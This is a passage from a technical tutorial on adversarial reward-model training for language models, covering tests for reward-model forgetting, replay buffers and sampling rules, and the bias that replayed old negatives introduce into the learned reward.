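The table shows that the reward model no longer penalises a failure, but not why. You can find out by training a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint on negatives from every round so far, in random order, and testing it on the stored answers. Suppose that in the invented run with forgetting, the new model scores 91% on round-1 outputs and the running model scores 52%. Then a model of this kind can learn to penalise the failure from the data. The running model had learned to do so after round 1, when it scored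 95%, so it has since forgotten.

| Running model penalises the old failure? | Fresh model penalises it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Forgetting, if the running model once penalised it |
| Yes | Yes | No forgetting; if the failure returns, look at rotation, the policy and the reward formula |
| No | No | The reward model cannot separate this failure from the demonstrations, even with all the data |

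If only the running model penalises the failure, the fresh one probably needs more training.

Pure rotation falls in the second or third row. The GRPO example belongs in the second because the running model scores padding below the demonstrations throughout. In the earlier game with a single length penalty, even a fresh penalty fitted to the same data could not penalise both long and short answers, so that game belongs in the third row and replay would not fix it.

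The first row requires that accuracy was once high, because a fresh model may do better for reasons unrelated to forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a classifier on 20 sets of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the sets in order, its average accuracy was 53%, compared with 83% when the same examples came in random order. Backward transfer was only −8 points, so most of the 30-point gap did not come from forgetting. With five passes per set, the gap was 46 points and backward transfer was −40. A reward model may likewise be more likely to forget if it takes many steps on each round's outputs.

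A second fresh model, trained only on the latest round, is a useful control. If it also fails to penalise the old outputs, the missing examples explain the failure. If it penalises them well, the latest data are sufficient, and something else, such as an excessive learning rate, has damaged the running model.

Another check is to freeze the policy at a checkpoint where its outputs are neither too long nor too short, and keep training the reward model on them. The length penalty in the earlier game would not change, because there is no excess to correct. If accuracy on the stored failures still falls, the policy's reactions cannot be the cause.

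One can also measure rotation from the gradients. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) combines the generator's and discriminator's gradients into one vector and examines how it changes near a point where training could settle. In the eigenvalues of the vector's matrix of derivatives, a positive real part means the players approach the point, and an imaginary part means they circle it. In the length game the eigenvalues are $\pm i$, so the players circle the point without approaching it. Adding $0.1x^2$ to the policy's loss and $0.1y^2$ to the reward model's loss changes the eigenvalues to $0.2\pm i$, and each full turn then shrinks the swings to about 28% of their previous size.

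Berard and colleagues found substantial rotation in the gradients of two kinds of GAN, on a mixture of Gaussians and on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. The GANs still reached stable points and performed well. Training can therefore succeed even when the gradients rotate, so showing that a policy cycles still requires examining its answers. Rotation would also be much noisier to measure in language models, because the policy's gradient comes from a limited number of sampled answers.

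### Step 5: Branch the run with and without replay

The previous steps can show that a reward model forgot padding and that the policy went back to it, but only an experiment can show that the first caused the second. Copy the policy, the reward model and the state of both optimisers from a checkpoint before the failure first returns. Continue from there in three ways:

- latest-only training;
- training with stored negatives added to each batch;
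- latest-only training with the same number of extra *current* negatives.

The third version is included because replay also gives the reward model more examples, and more examples might help whatever their age. The test also needs a definition of a return, set in advance, such as padding in more than 30% of answers after it has fallen below 5%.

Each version needs several random seeds, because adversarial training varies a lot between runs. *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* (Chen, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) reports three training runs of a large image GAN with an extra task for the discriminator and three without it. The runs were scored by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of real and generated images; lower is better. The mean and standard deviation were 23.6 ± 0.1 with the extra task and 71.6 ± 66.3 without it, so a single run without the task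 could have scored well or very badly.

Suppose all three latest-only runs cycle and none of the three replay runs does. If replay made no difference and three of the six runs were going to cycle anyway, the chance of this split would be 1 in 20. With four runs of each kind, the chance would be 1 in 70.

The developer should then repeat step 2 on every branch. If replay keeps the reward model's accuracy on old failures high and the policy stops returning to them, forgetting was probably the cause. If accuracy stays high but the policy still cycles, the reward model had been forgetting, but this did not cause the cycling. If replay stops the cycling even though accuracy on old failures is the same in every branch, replay must have worked in some other way, perhaps by making the reward model adapt more slowly to the current policy.

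### The evidence from image models

Most of the direct evidence that discriminators forget dates from around 2018 and comes from image GANs that are small by current standards. Thanh-Tung and Tran scored old fakes with later discriminators, on the eight clusters and on a fixed set of fake MNIST digits, which effectively filled in parts of the step 2 table.

They also plotted how the discriminator's score changed along a line through a real MNIST digit, in a random direction that gradually turned the image into noise. A good discriminator should score the real digit highest. But at iteration 100,000 the score fell steadily along the line, both before and after the real digit, and at iteration 200,000 it rose in the same direction. This held for every image they plotted, and all ten runs of the experiment gave the same overall result. They conclude that what the discriminator had learned by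 iteration 200,000 was no use for separating the fakes of iteration 100,000 from real digits.

The networks in this experiment had three hidden layers of 512 units and were trained with plain gradient descent. Adam, an optimiser that carries over information from earlier gradients, made the discriminator more stable on the eight clusters. But with Adam on MNIST, the generator's images still changed from one digit to another during training.

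The controls were informative but did not isolate forgetting. When Thanh-Tung and Tran penalised steep changes in the discriminator's score, it consistently scored the fixed fake digits below 0.5. In a CIFAR-10 comparison, they gave real images ten times the weight of fakes in the discriminator's loss, so that it would not forget real images far from the current fakes. The average Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, rose from 2.05 to 3.38 over ten runs, and its standard deviation fell from 0.91 to 0.08. However, a related gradient penalty also stops the rotation in the Dirac-GAN, and rotation would also make the score slope one way and later the other. The experiments show clearly that discriminators stop recognising old fakes, but they are weaker evidence that missing examples are the reason, because Thanh-Tung and Tran did not compare the running discriminator with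 a fresh one trained on all past fakes.

Chen and colleagues first trained a classifier on a toy sequence of ten tasks, each of which was to separate one CIFAR-10 class from the other nine. Each task lasted 1,000 iterations, and accuracy fell almost to the chance level of 50% at every switch. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because a picture of a car is a positive example in one task and a negative one in the next, so remembering the old task perfectly would not help with the new one. Labels don't change this way in a GAN, where old fakes are still fake. The second pass through the tasks is better evidence of forgetting, because the classifier did no better than on the first pass and so had kept nothing useful.

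To reduce forgetting, they gave the discriminator a second task that does not depend on the generator. They turned images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and used the real ones to train the discriminator to identify the angle. In the toy sequence, accuracy no longer fell to 50% when the task switched, and it kept improving across tasks.

They then looked for the same effect in real GAN training. Every 100,000 iterations, they trained a linear classifier on the discriminator's internal features to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large image dataset. For the ordinary GAN, accuracy rose until about 500,000 iterations and then fell. After a million iterations, the best layer gave 8.3% accuracy, compared with 38.3% for a GAN with the angle task and a modified generator. The drop coincided with unstable training, but the instability may have caused the drop rather than resulted from it.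 The test also measures how well the features distinguish image classes, which is only indirectly related to recognising old fakes.

The angle task improved image quality on three of four datasets. The figures are the best FID from three seeds.

| Dataset | Ordinary GAN | With the angle task |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.7 | 17.1 |
| ImageNet | 56.7 | 47.6 |
| Bedrooms | 16.0 | 13.7 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 23.8 | 26.1 |

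Chen and colleagues suggest that the task didn't help because the faces were too alike and the angle was too uninformative. These gains come from better features in general, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from preventing forgetting.

A similar test on a language model's reward model would be more relevant here, but there is less evidence from such models. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) reports that a reward model became slightly worse when it trained only on comparisons between versions of the policy, without data from its initial distribution. The paper's hypothesis is that the initial data prevent forgetting. Scoring those data with each successive reward model would test this directly.

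### Other reasons for an oscillating reward

A reward of 0.6 at step 1,000 and a reward of 0.6 at step 2,000 come from different reward models, so they do not represent the same quality. The reward curve can fall because the policy got worse or because the reward model started scoring the same answers lower. Scoring all the stored answers with one fixed reward model removes this ambiguity. Cai and colleagues' critic oscillated, but the policy's rotation through the same strategies was better evidence of cycling.

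A learning rate that is too high can cause oscillation without a second player. If a parameter's best value is 0 and each update multiplies it by −0.9, it goes from 1 to −0.9 to 0.81, overshooting every time. Lowering the learning rate removes this kind of oscillation, but in the alternating length game, halving the step size leaves the swings about as large and only slows them, so that a full cycle takes about 25 steps instead of 12. Holding the policy fixed also distinguishes the two causes, because a reward model whose learning rate is too high will keep oscillating.

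The reward model may also have stopped distinguishing good answers from bad ones. If it gives nearly the same score to every answer, GRPO's normalisation gives differences of 0.001 as much influence as differences of 1, which trains the policy on noise. In the step 2 table, that reward model's accuracy would be near 50% across its whole row, including on current outputs, whereas under forgetting it is low only on old outputs.

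A row like this can also appear after training has succeeded. Olsson and colleagues trained a GAN on a simple Gaussian distribution, which the generator had learned by iteration 8,000. After that, the discriminators no longer made useful judgements, although discriminators trained against ten past versions of the generator could still judge old samples. Training a fresh reward model helps identify the cause here too. If it also cannot distinguish the current answers from the demonstrations, the policy may have matched the demonstrations. If it can distinguish them easily, the running reward model is the problem.

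Some oscillation is harmless because several styles are equally good. For example, experts may answer half of the prompts with bulleted lists and half with paragraphs, while the policy drifts from mostly lists to mostly paragraphs and back. An independent grader would rate the two phases about equally. The policy still doesn't match the experts' even mix, but neither style is a failure that the reward model needs to keep penalizing.

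Finally, the policy may also forget. *RLoop* (2025) finds that, in the later stages of standard reinforcement learning, a language model loses about 30% of what it learned early in training. Errors could therefore return even if the reward model still penalises them. The test in step 2 works for policies too, with old problems in place of old answers. *SyncLoop* (2025) trains a model on mathematical problems in several rounds. When tested on first-round problems, the second-round model got more of them completely wrong than before. If a policy shows this pattern while the reward model's accuracy on old failures stays high, the policy needs to train on the old prompts again, and storing more negatives for the reward model would not help.

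## Which past outputs to keep and how to sample them

If the tests suggest forgetting, the developer has to decide which old answers to store and how to sample negatives from them. Text takes up little disk space, so batch size is a tighter limit than storage. At each step, the reward model can train on perhaps a few hundred of the policy's hundreds of thousands of answers, so a poor sampling rule can miss a failure even if every example of it is stored.

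### What to store

Each stored answer needs its prompt and the demonstration for that prompt, because the pairwise loss compares two responses to the same prompt. The cross-entropy loss does not require pairs. Without them, though, if the old negatives were mostly about cooking and the current demonstrations mostly about law, the reward model could lower its loss by giving low scores to anything about cooking.

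The record should also include the number of the checkpoint that generated the answer and the log-probability that the policy gave it at the time. The checkpoint number allows sampling by age. Comparing the old log-probability with the current policy's shows whether the answer has become more or less likely. If the log-probability has fallen from −200 to −260, the policy is $e^{60}$ times less likely to produce that exact text. A rise is a useful warning, but a fall is only weak evidence that the mistake is gone, because the policy might still make it in other words.

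The sampling temperature, which controls how random the policy's word choices are, is also worth recording. *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) trained discriminators on summaries that one generator wrote at different temperatures. A discriminator trained at temperature 1 gave other summaries sampled at that temperature an average probability of 0.23 of being human-written, but gave 0.76 to summaries from the same generator at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely word. Summaries written at temperature 1 by a checkpoint from one epoch earlier got 0.31. Changing the temperature raised the score far more than going back an epoch did, so a buffer filled at one temperature may not prepare a reward model for the same policy at another.

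A run that saves 1,000 answers a step for 500 steps, with eight answers per prompt, stores 500,000 answers to 62,500 prompts. If every answer is 2,048 tokens long, the limit that *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) sets for stories, the answers take about 4.1 gigabytes at 4 bytes per token. The prompts and their demonstrations add about 0.6 gigabytes, assuming 500 tokens per prompt and 2,048 per demonstration. Storing a checkpoint number and a total log-probability for each answer adds only 4 megabytes, but storing a log-probability for every token would add another 4.1 gigabytes. Without the per-token log-probabilities, the whole history takes about 4.7 gigabytes, about a third of the 14 gigabytes needed for one copy of a 7-billion-parameter policy at 2 bytes per parameter.

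### Keeping everything, or only the latest outputs

The simplest rule is to keep every answer and draw negatives at random from the whole store. No example is lost, but each step's share of the store shrinks as the run goes on, from 1% at step 100 to 0.2% at step 500.

Once a first-in-first-out buffer is full, each new answer overwrites the oldest one. With 20,000 slots and 1,000 new answers a step, it holds the answers from the last 20 steps. Scialom and colleagues used this kind of buffer for text, filling it from the last $K$ training steps and taking 1% of the discriminator's training examples from it.

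The earlier example with three failures shows the weakness of keeping only a window of recent outputs. The honest answer still scores 0.52 and the other scores change by the same rules, but the batch now contains the policy's outputs from both the current round and the previous round.

| Round | Scores of A, B, C | Policy uses | Failures in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | A | A |
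| 2 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.70 | B | A, B |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | C | B, C |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 | Honest answer | C |
| 5 | 0.70, 0.45, 0.10 | A | A |
| 6 | 0.10, 0.625, 0.40 | B | A, B |
| 7 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.55 | C | B, C |
| 8 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 | Honest answer | C |

The scores in round 8 are the same as in round 4, so the policy repeats A, B, C and the honest answer forever. Latest-only training gave a cycle of three rounds, all failures. The window adds one honest round to that cycle but doesn't end it.

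Larger windows follow the same pattern, with a window of $w$ rounds giving a cycle of $w+2$ rounds, three of them failures and $w-1$ honest. A window of 10 gives nine honest rounds in every 12. With a window of 100, the policy stays honest from round 4 to round 102, and then A returns. A window is long enough if it outlasts the remaining training, but if training runs longer than expected, the policy may relapse long after the developer has stopped looking for the failure.

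### Reservoir sampling

A reservoir buffer also has a fixed number of slots, $N$, but it holds a uniform random sample of everything the policy has written so far. The first $N$ answers fill the slots. For each later answer, number $n$, the program draws a whole number $j$ at random from 1 to $n$. If $j$ is at most $N$, the new answer overwrites the one in slot $j$. Otherwise, the program discards the new answer.

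After $n$ answers, each one is in the buffer with probability $N/n$, whether it came first or last. To see why, suppose the claim holds after $n-1$ answers, so that each is in the buffer with probability $N/(n-1)$. Answer $n$ enters with probability $N/n$, as required. An older answer that is in the buffer loses its slot only if $j$ is exactly that slot's number, which has probability $1/n$, so it survives with probability $(n-1)/n$. The chance that it is still there is therefore

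$$\frac{N}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac{N}{n}$$

The claim is true when $n=N$, because every answer is then in the buffer, and it therefore holds for every later $n$. With 20,000 slots and 500,000 answers, each answer has a 4% chance of being in the buffer at the end. The method doesn't require knowing the length of the run in advance.

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) compares a reservoir with a sliding window in poker. The program plays against itself and stores, for the decisions it faces, how much better or worse each action would have done than its current strategy. A neural network then learns to predict these values, and the next round of play uses its predictions. The paper measures progress by exploitability, which is roughly how much an ideal opponent could win from the program. Once the memory was full, exploitability kept falling with a reservoir but began to rise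 with a sliding window, even when the memory was large enough for many rounds of play.

This is strong evidence for reservoirs in that algorithm, but only part of it applies to reward models. The poker network must predict an average over all past rounds, so its theory requires a uniform sample of the past, whereas a reward model only has to correctly score the failures that might return. The poker experiments also suggest that a good memory is not enough. When the program fine-tuned one network throughout instead of training a new one from scratch each round, its final exploitability was about 50% higher. Reward models in the adversarial loop normally train continuously, like the fine-tuned network.

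*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* also describes a compromise between old and new data. Its method weights each stored item by the number of the round that produced it, so an item from round 200 counts twice as much as one from round 100. The latest half of the history then has about three quarters of the total weight. This weighting sped up convergence and left the final exploitability about the same. One could weight stored negatives the same way, without deleting any. A simpler compromise is to keep both a first-in-first-out buffer and a reservoir, as Damani and colleagues do.

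### One block per checkpoint

Another option is to save a block of answers at regular intervals, for example 400 answers every ten steps. After 500 steps, the store holds 50 blocks, or 20,000 answers. To draw a negative, the program picks a block at random and then an answer from it. When the store is full, the developer can delete every second block and double the interval between new ones.

Blocks guarantee that every part of the run is represented. This adds little in a large buffer, since a reservoir of 20,000 slots would hold about 40 answers from each of the 500 steps. With only 500 slots, a reservoir would hold nothing from about 37% of the steps. But a failure can come and go between blocks. If the developer saves a block every 50 steps, a failure that lasts 10 steps has only a 20% chance of appearing in a block.

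A developer could also save the old policies and use them to generate new negatives. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* mentions a similar choice for poker, where the program can save the network from every round, or only some rounds, and play from one chosen at random. A saved policy can answer the prompts in the current batch and supply new examples of an old failure, which makes it harder for the reward model to memorise a few stored answers. But each copy of a 7-billion-parameter policy takes three times as much space as the entire text history, and generating answers takes far longer than reading them from disk.

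### Buffers in image models

Replaying old outputs to a discriminator goes back at least to 2016, when Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues introduced SimGAN in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*. SimGAN makes computer-rendered images look real. For example, it can turn rendered eyes into realistic training images for a network that estimates where a person is looking. To keep the discriminator from forgetting old artefacts, they trained it partly on a buffer of SimGAN's past outputs.

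The buffer held a fixed number of images, $B$. Half of the $b$ refined images in each discriminator batch came from the current network and half came from the buffer. After each iteration, $b/2$ newly refined images replaced randomly chosen images in the buffer.

SimGAN replaces stored images at a constant rate, whereas a reservoir adds new answers less and less often as the run goes on, which protects the old ones. Each image in SimGAN's buffer therefore survives an iteration with probability $1-b/(2B)$. If $B$ were 10,000 and $b$ were 512, this would be 97.4%, and half of the images from any period would be gone after 27 iterations. The buffer thus favors recent images, but without a sharp age cutoff.

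Shrivastava and colleagues tested SimGAN with and without the buffer. A gaze-estimating network trained on images refined with the buffer had an average error of 7.8 degrees on real photographs, compared with 12.2 degrees for one trained on images refined without it. A network trained on the original renderings had an error of 11.2 degrees, so refining the images without the buffer gave worse results than not refining them. The images refined without the buffer also had obvious artefacts around the corners of the eyes.

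The improvement is large, and it did not come from extra negatives, because old images replaced half of the new ones in each batch. But the comparison gives only one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between runs. It also used only one buffer size and one replacement rule, and did not test whether later discriminators still recognised old artefacts, so the buffer may have worked by preventing forgetting or by slowing the discriminator's reaction to the newest images.

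Zhu, Park and colleagues adopted the idea for CycleGAN in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017). CycleGAN learns to turn images of one kind into another, such as horses into zebras. Its discriminators train on a buffer of 50 previously generated images, which is meant to reduce oscillation. CycleGAN processes one image at a time, so the buffer reaches back only some tens of updates, out of roughly 200,000 when training on about 1,000 horse and zebra photographs for 200 epochs. The buffer may smooth out rapid swings, but it can't stop a discriminator from forgetting an artefact from much earlier in training. The main ablation study removes parts of CycleGAN's loss but not the buffer, so it doesn't show how much the buffer contributed.

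### When a uniform sample misses a failure

In the earlier run that stores 1,000 answers a step for 500 steps, a failure that filled every answer for 10 steps and then disappeared would make up 10,000 of the 500,000 stored answers, or 2%. If the reward model trains on 256 replayed negatives per batch, drawn uniformly, about 5 of them will show this failure, and more than 99% of batches will contain at least one example of it.

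If the failure appeared in only 1% of the answers during those 10 steps, the store holds just 100 examples of it. A batch of 256 then contains 0.05 of them on average, so the failure turns up in about one batch in 20. A reservoir of 20,000 slots gives the same average but would hold only about four of the 100 examples. A reservoir of 5,000 would hold one on average, with a 37% chance of holding none.

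Whether one batch in 20 is enough depends on how fast the failure's score recovers in batches without it. In the three-failure example, the policy uses A again once A's score rises from 0.1 to above 0.52. If the score recovers 4% of the remaining distance in each batch without A, this takes 19 batches, and more than a third of the gaps between A's appearances are at least that long. At 1% per batch, it takes 75 batches, and only about one gap in 50 is long enough. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that a single example among 256 brings the score all the way back down to 0.1.

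Uniform sampling should work well for failures that once dominated the policy's outputs, and poorly for those that were rare or appeared only briefly in a long run. Rare failures still matter. A failure may be rare in the stored outputs only because the reward model penalised it before the policy could adopt it, and the policy may adopt it later if the penalty disappears. If the policy does relapse, the failure fills the current outputs and the reward model trains on it again, which partly corrects the problem.

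### Giving priority to answers that score too high

The alternative is to draw a stored answer more often when the current reward model scores it too high. One way is to draw each answer with probability proportional to its current loss as a negative example, $-\log(1-D)$. This loss is about 22 times as large at $D=0.9$ as at $D=0.1$, so a bad answer that the reward model no longer penalises is that much more likely to enter the batch, until the model relearns to penalise it. Some self-play programs choose past opponents in a similar way.

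The table compares the rules at step 500 for a failure that occurred in steps 101 to 110. Each fixed-size buffer has 20,000 slots. For the last row, the reward model scores the failure 0.9 and every other stored answer 0.1.

| Rule | Examples per 256 draws, if the failure filled those steps | If it was 1% of answers in those steps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, draw uniformly | 5.1 | 0.05 |
| First in, first out | 0 | 0 |
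| Overwrite random slots with every new answer | 0 | 0 |
| Reservoir | 5.1 | 0.05 |
| One block every 10 steps | 5.1 | 0.05 |
| Keep everything, draw by current loss | 79 | 1.1 |

With prioritized sampling, the rare failure appears about once per batch instead of in one batch out of 20. The common failure does not need prioritizing, and 79 near-identical negatives in a batch of 256 could crowd out other examples. Capping the number of examples drawn from any one checkpoint would prevent this.

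Scoring all 500,000 answers at every step would take far too much compute. The developer could instead draw 2,048 answers uniformly, score them, and train on the 256 with the highest scores. This makes a forgotten failure at most eight times as frequent in training, so the rare failure would appear in about one batch in three. The extra scoring requires no gradient updates, but the reward model must still run on eight times as many stored answers. Another option is to rescore the whole store every 50 steps, which averages 10,000 scores per step, but a failure that the reward model forgot after the last rescoring would not be sampled more often until the next one.

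The more serious problem is that some old answers score highly because they are good. The label "not expert" shows only who wrote an answer, so sampling the highest scorers most often trains the reward model hardest against the policy's best answers. In the earlier optimal-discriminator example, a response's score fell from 0.5 to 0.1 when its share of the negatives rose from 2% to 18%. Prioritized sampling could cause the same drop for a good response.

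One can correct for this by weighting each answer in the batch in inverse proportion to its chance of being drawn. However, a full correction restores the average loss of uniform sampling, because the rare failure appears more often but counts for less each time. This makes training steadier but doesn't increase the failure's total weight in the loss.

A better safeguard would be to store each answer's score when the reward model first trains on it, and to give priority to answers whose scores have since risen. An answer that went from 0.1 to 0.9 is probably a forgotten failure, while one that has always scored about 0.5 may simply be good. The reward model may have been wrong the first time, so an independent grader should check a sample of these answers before they get much weight. If the developer has already labelled the failures, it is simpler to include a few examples of each known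 type in every batch and draw the rest uniformly, in case some types have gone unnoticed.

SimGAN, CycleGAN and the poker program did not select stored items by how badly the network currently handled them, so the argument for prioritized replay here is based on arithmetic, not experiments. That argument is strongest when the test on old outputs shows that the reward model still forgets a particular failure despite uniform replay.

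## How much history to mix in and what it does to the reward

Replay changes the reward as well as what the reward model remembers. When some of the negatives are old, the reward model learns to tell the expert's outputs from a mix of outputs by the current policy and its predecessors. Its score then pushes the policy away from whatever the predecessors did too often. This helps if they padded their answers, but does harm if they gave good answers in the wrong proportions, because the policy overcorrects. The current share α, the fraction of negatives that the current policy wrote, controls the strength of both effects.

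### The optimum with old negatives

Write $h(y)$ for the probability of drawing response $y$ from the history. Each negative comes from the current policy with probability α and from the history otherwise, so the negatives follow the distribution

$$m(y) = \alpha\,\pi_t(y) + (1-\alpha)\,h(y)$$

The loss keeps its earlier form, with $m$ in place of $\pi_t$, and the same derivation gives

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p_E(y)}{p_E(y)+m(y)},\qquad \log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)}=\log\frac{p_E(y)}{m(y)}$$

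Many methods use the second expression, the log-odds, directly as the reward. The pairwise loss compares two responses, $a$ and $b$, one from the expert and the other a negative. The odds that $a$ is the expert's are $p_E(a)\,m(b)$ to $p_E(b)\,m(a)$. The loss fits $r(a)-r(b)$ to the logarithm of those odds, so the best $r$ is again $\log(p_E/m)$, plus a constant for each prompt.

Suppose the expert pads one answer in 1,000, counting all padded answers to a prompt as one response. Padding makes up 20% of the history, but the policy now pads only one answer in 10,000. Under latest-only training, the optimal log-odds for padding are $\log(0.001/0.0001)\approx +2.3$. The ideal reward model therefore favours padding, because the policy now pads less often than the expert. With α = 0.5, the padding in the history raises $m$ to about 0.1. The log-odds fall to −4.6, so the ideal reward model disfavours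 padding.

Old negatives also displace current failures from the training data. Since $m$ is never less than $\alpha\pi_t$, replay can raise the optimal log-odds of a response by at most $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 0.7 for α = 0.5 and 2.3 for α = 0.1. If a new failure makes up 18% of the policy's answers, 2% of the expert's and none of the history, its optimal log-odds are −2.2 under latest-only training, −1.5 with α = 0.5 and +0.1 with α = 0.1. The reward model may therefore not penalise a new failure if nearly all the negatives are old.

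### The bias against earlier habits

Suppose the expert answers a prompt with a bulleted list half the time and with paragraphs the other half. Earlier policies produced more lists, so the history is 80% lists and 20% paragraphs. The current policy already matches the expert, and α is 0.5. The negatives are then 65% lists and 35% paragraphs, which gives lists log-odds of $\log(0.5/0.65)\approx-0.26$ and paragraphs $\log(0.5/0.35)\approx+0.36$. Because paragraphs get a higher reward, training moves the policy away from the expert.

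The reward is flat only when $m=p_E$. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_t = p_E+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(p_E-h)$$

The policy's error is the history's error multiplied by $-(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With α = 0.5 the multiplier is −1. The history has 30 percentage points too many lists, so the reward is flat when the policy writes 30 points too few, which is 20% lists and 80% paragraphs. The table shows how the policy's error depends on α.

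| Current share α | Log-odds of lists and paragraphs when the policy matches the expert | Lists / paragraphs at which the reward is flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.06, +0.06 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| 0.75 | −0.14, +0.16 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.26, +0.36 | 0.20 / 0.80 |
| 0.25 | −0.37, +0.60 | None; the policy stops writing lists |

Below α = 0.375, the old lists alone make up more than half of the negatives. The current policy can't write enough paragraphs to balance them, so training pushes it to write only paragraphs.

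Training moves toward these points. With the reward model fixed at its optimum, a small step that raises the policy's expected log-odds also reduces the KL divergence of $m$ from $p_E$. Training therefore makes the mixture resemble the expert, and the policy resembles the expert only if the history does too.

The small numbers in the second column give little protection under GRPO's normalisation. If a group contains four lists and four paragraphs that differ only in format, each list gets an advantage of −1 and each paragraph +1, whether the gap in log-odds is 0.62 (α = 0.5) or 0.12 (α = 0.9). In real groups, the answers also differ in accuracy, tone and other ways, and these differences would usually outweigh a gap of 0.12 but might not outweigh one of 0.62.

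Outright failures in the history cause no such bias. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the history consists of answers the expert never gives, and the rest has the expert's own mix of lists and paragraphs. When the policy matches the expert, every good answer has the same log-odds, $-\log\big(1-(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)$, so the reward doesn't push the policy away from the expert. The harm comes only from stored answers that the expert would also give. A history of only confirmed failures would leave the optimal reward unbiased for any α above zero, although the penalty on new failures would still shrink by up to $\log(1/\alpha)$. Filtering a buffer down to confirmed failures is difficult, and a later section covers good outputs stored as negatives.

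The constant can matter when the reward model gives a reward at every token. With α = 0.5 and a history containing only failures, each good token gets about +0.7 even after the policy has matched the expert, so longer answers get a higher total reward. If the reward model gives one score per answer instead, GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's mean.

### Why the bias fades

The policy's newer answers also enter the history and gradually correct its proportions. Suppose the history is a uniform sample of the first 100 rounds and contains 80% lists, α is 0.5, and the policy moves to the flat point in every later round. The policy first writes 20% lists, which lowers the history's share of lists and moves the flat point back towards the expert's share. By round 200, the history has about 57% lists and the policy writes about 43%. By round 400, the policy writes 48%. The overcorrection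 balances the history sooner, since a policy that wrote exactly 50% lists from round 100 onward would leave 65% lists in the history at round 200.

A very short history can make things worse. If it holds only the previous round, and that round had 80% lists, the policy goes to 20%. The next history then has 20% lists, so the policy goes back to 80%, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. A real policy takes many small steps rather than jumping to the flat point, which would soften these swings. They have the same cause as the larger overshoot that replay produced in the earlier length game.

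When the history is sampled uniformly from the whole run, the same dilution that reduces the bias also weakens the protection against old failures. If padding made up 20% of the history at round 100 and the policy has hardly padded since, it makes up about 2% at round 1,000. In the earlier example, this raises the optimal log-odds for padding from −4.6 to −2.3. Including a few examples of each known failure in every batch, as suggested earlier, would avoid this.

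### Weighting old answers back to the current policy

Statistics has a standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution. Importance weighting multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the desired distribution to its probability under the one that produced it. For stored negatives,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim h}\left[\frac{\pi_t(y)}{h(y)}\log\big(1-D(y)\big)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[\log(1-D(y))\big]$$

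Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) give this correction in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* for a discriminator that trains on a replay buffer of robot behaviour, and describe the buffer as a mixture of all the policies that appeared during training.

The right-hand side is the latest-only loss. The weights therefore remove the bias but bring back the problem that replay was meant to solve. A padded answer has a weight of $0.0001/0.2=0.0005$ in the example above, so 2,000 stored copies count as much as one ordinary negative. The optimal log-odds for padding return to +2.3.

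For long text, the weights also vary too much to be usable. An answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so small differences between the old and current policies multiply. If the current policy gives each token a log-probability that is 0.02 higher, the difference over 500 tokens is 10, and the answer's weight is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which would dominate the batch. If the differences instead vary independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, the log-weights of 500-token answers have a variance of 5. Averaging 256 weighted answers is then about as precise as averaging one or two unweighted ones.

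Dividing by $m$ instead of $h$ limits the damage. If the batch contains both current and old answers, the weight $\pi_t/m$ cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, which is 2 for α = 0.5. But the abandoned failures still get almost no weight. Kostrikov and colleagues left out the weights because the probabilities are hard to estimate and the updates can vary widely. They report that their method worked well without the weights.

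In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) object that the unweighted method does not guarantee successful imitation, especially when the data in the buffer differs greatly from what the current policy does. Their method, AILBoost, gives the newest policy's data a fixed share of the weight and shrinks every older policy's weight by the same factor each round. If the newest share is 5%, policies more than 100 rounds old together have about 0.6% of the total weight, so a failure the policy stopped making long ago counts almost as little as it would in a first-in-first-out buffer.

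AILBoost handles the remaining bias by treating the weighted collection of all its policies as the trained policy. It picks one of them at random at the start of each episode, so matching the mixture to the expert is the right goal. In the list example, using the current policy half the time and the history's policies the other half gives 50% lists. For a language model, this would mean answering some prompts with old checkpoints, including any that padded. Chang and colleagues report that AILBoost outperformed Discriminator-Actor-Critic on simulated control tasks, both from state measurements and from images. They credit the weighting, but AILBoost also trains its discriminator with a different loss.

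### Weights that favour high-scoring old samples

Importance weights can serve another purpose. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, assume that the expert produces behaviour $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, where $r$ is the reward to be learned. (They write it as a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed.) Fitting $r$ requires the sum of $e^{r(y)}$ over every possible behaviour, which is too large to compute. They estimate it from samples by all the policies so far, and each sample counts in proportion to

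$$\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i(y)}$$

where $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ are the policies that supplied the samples. Training lowers the reward of each sample in proportion to this weight and raises the reward of the demonstrations.

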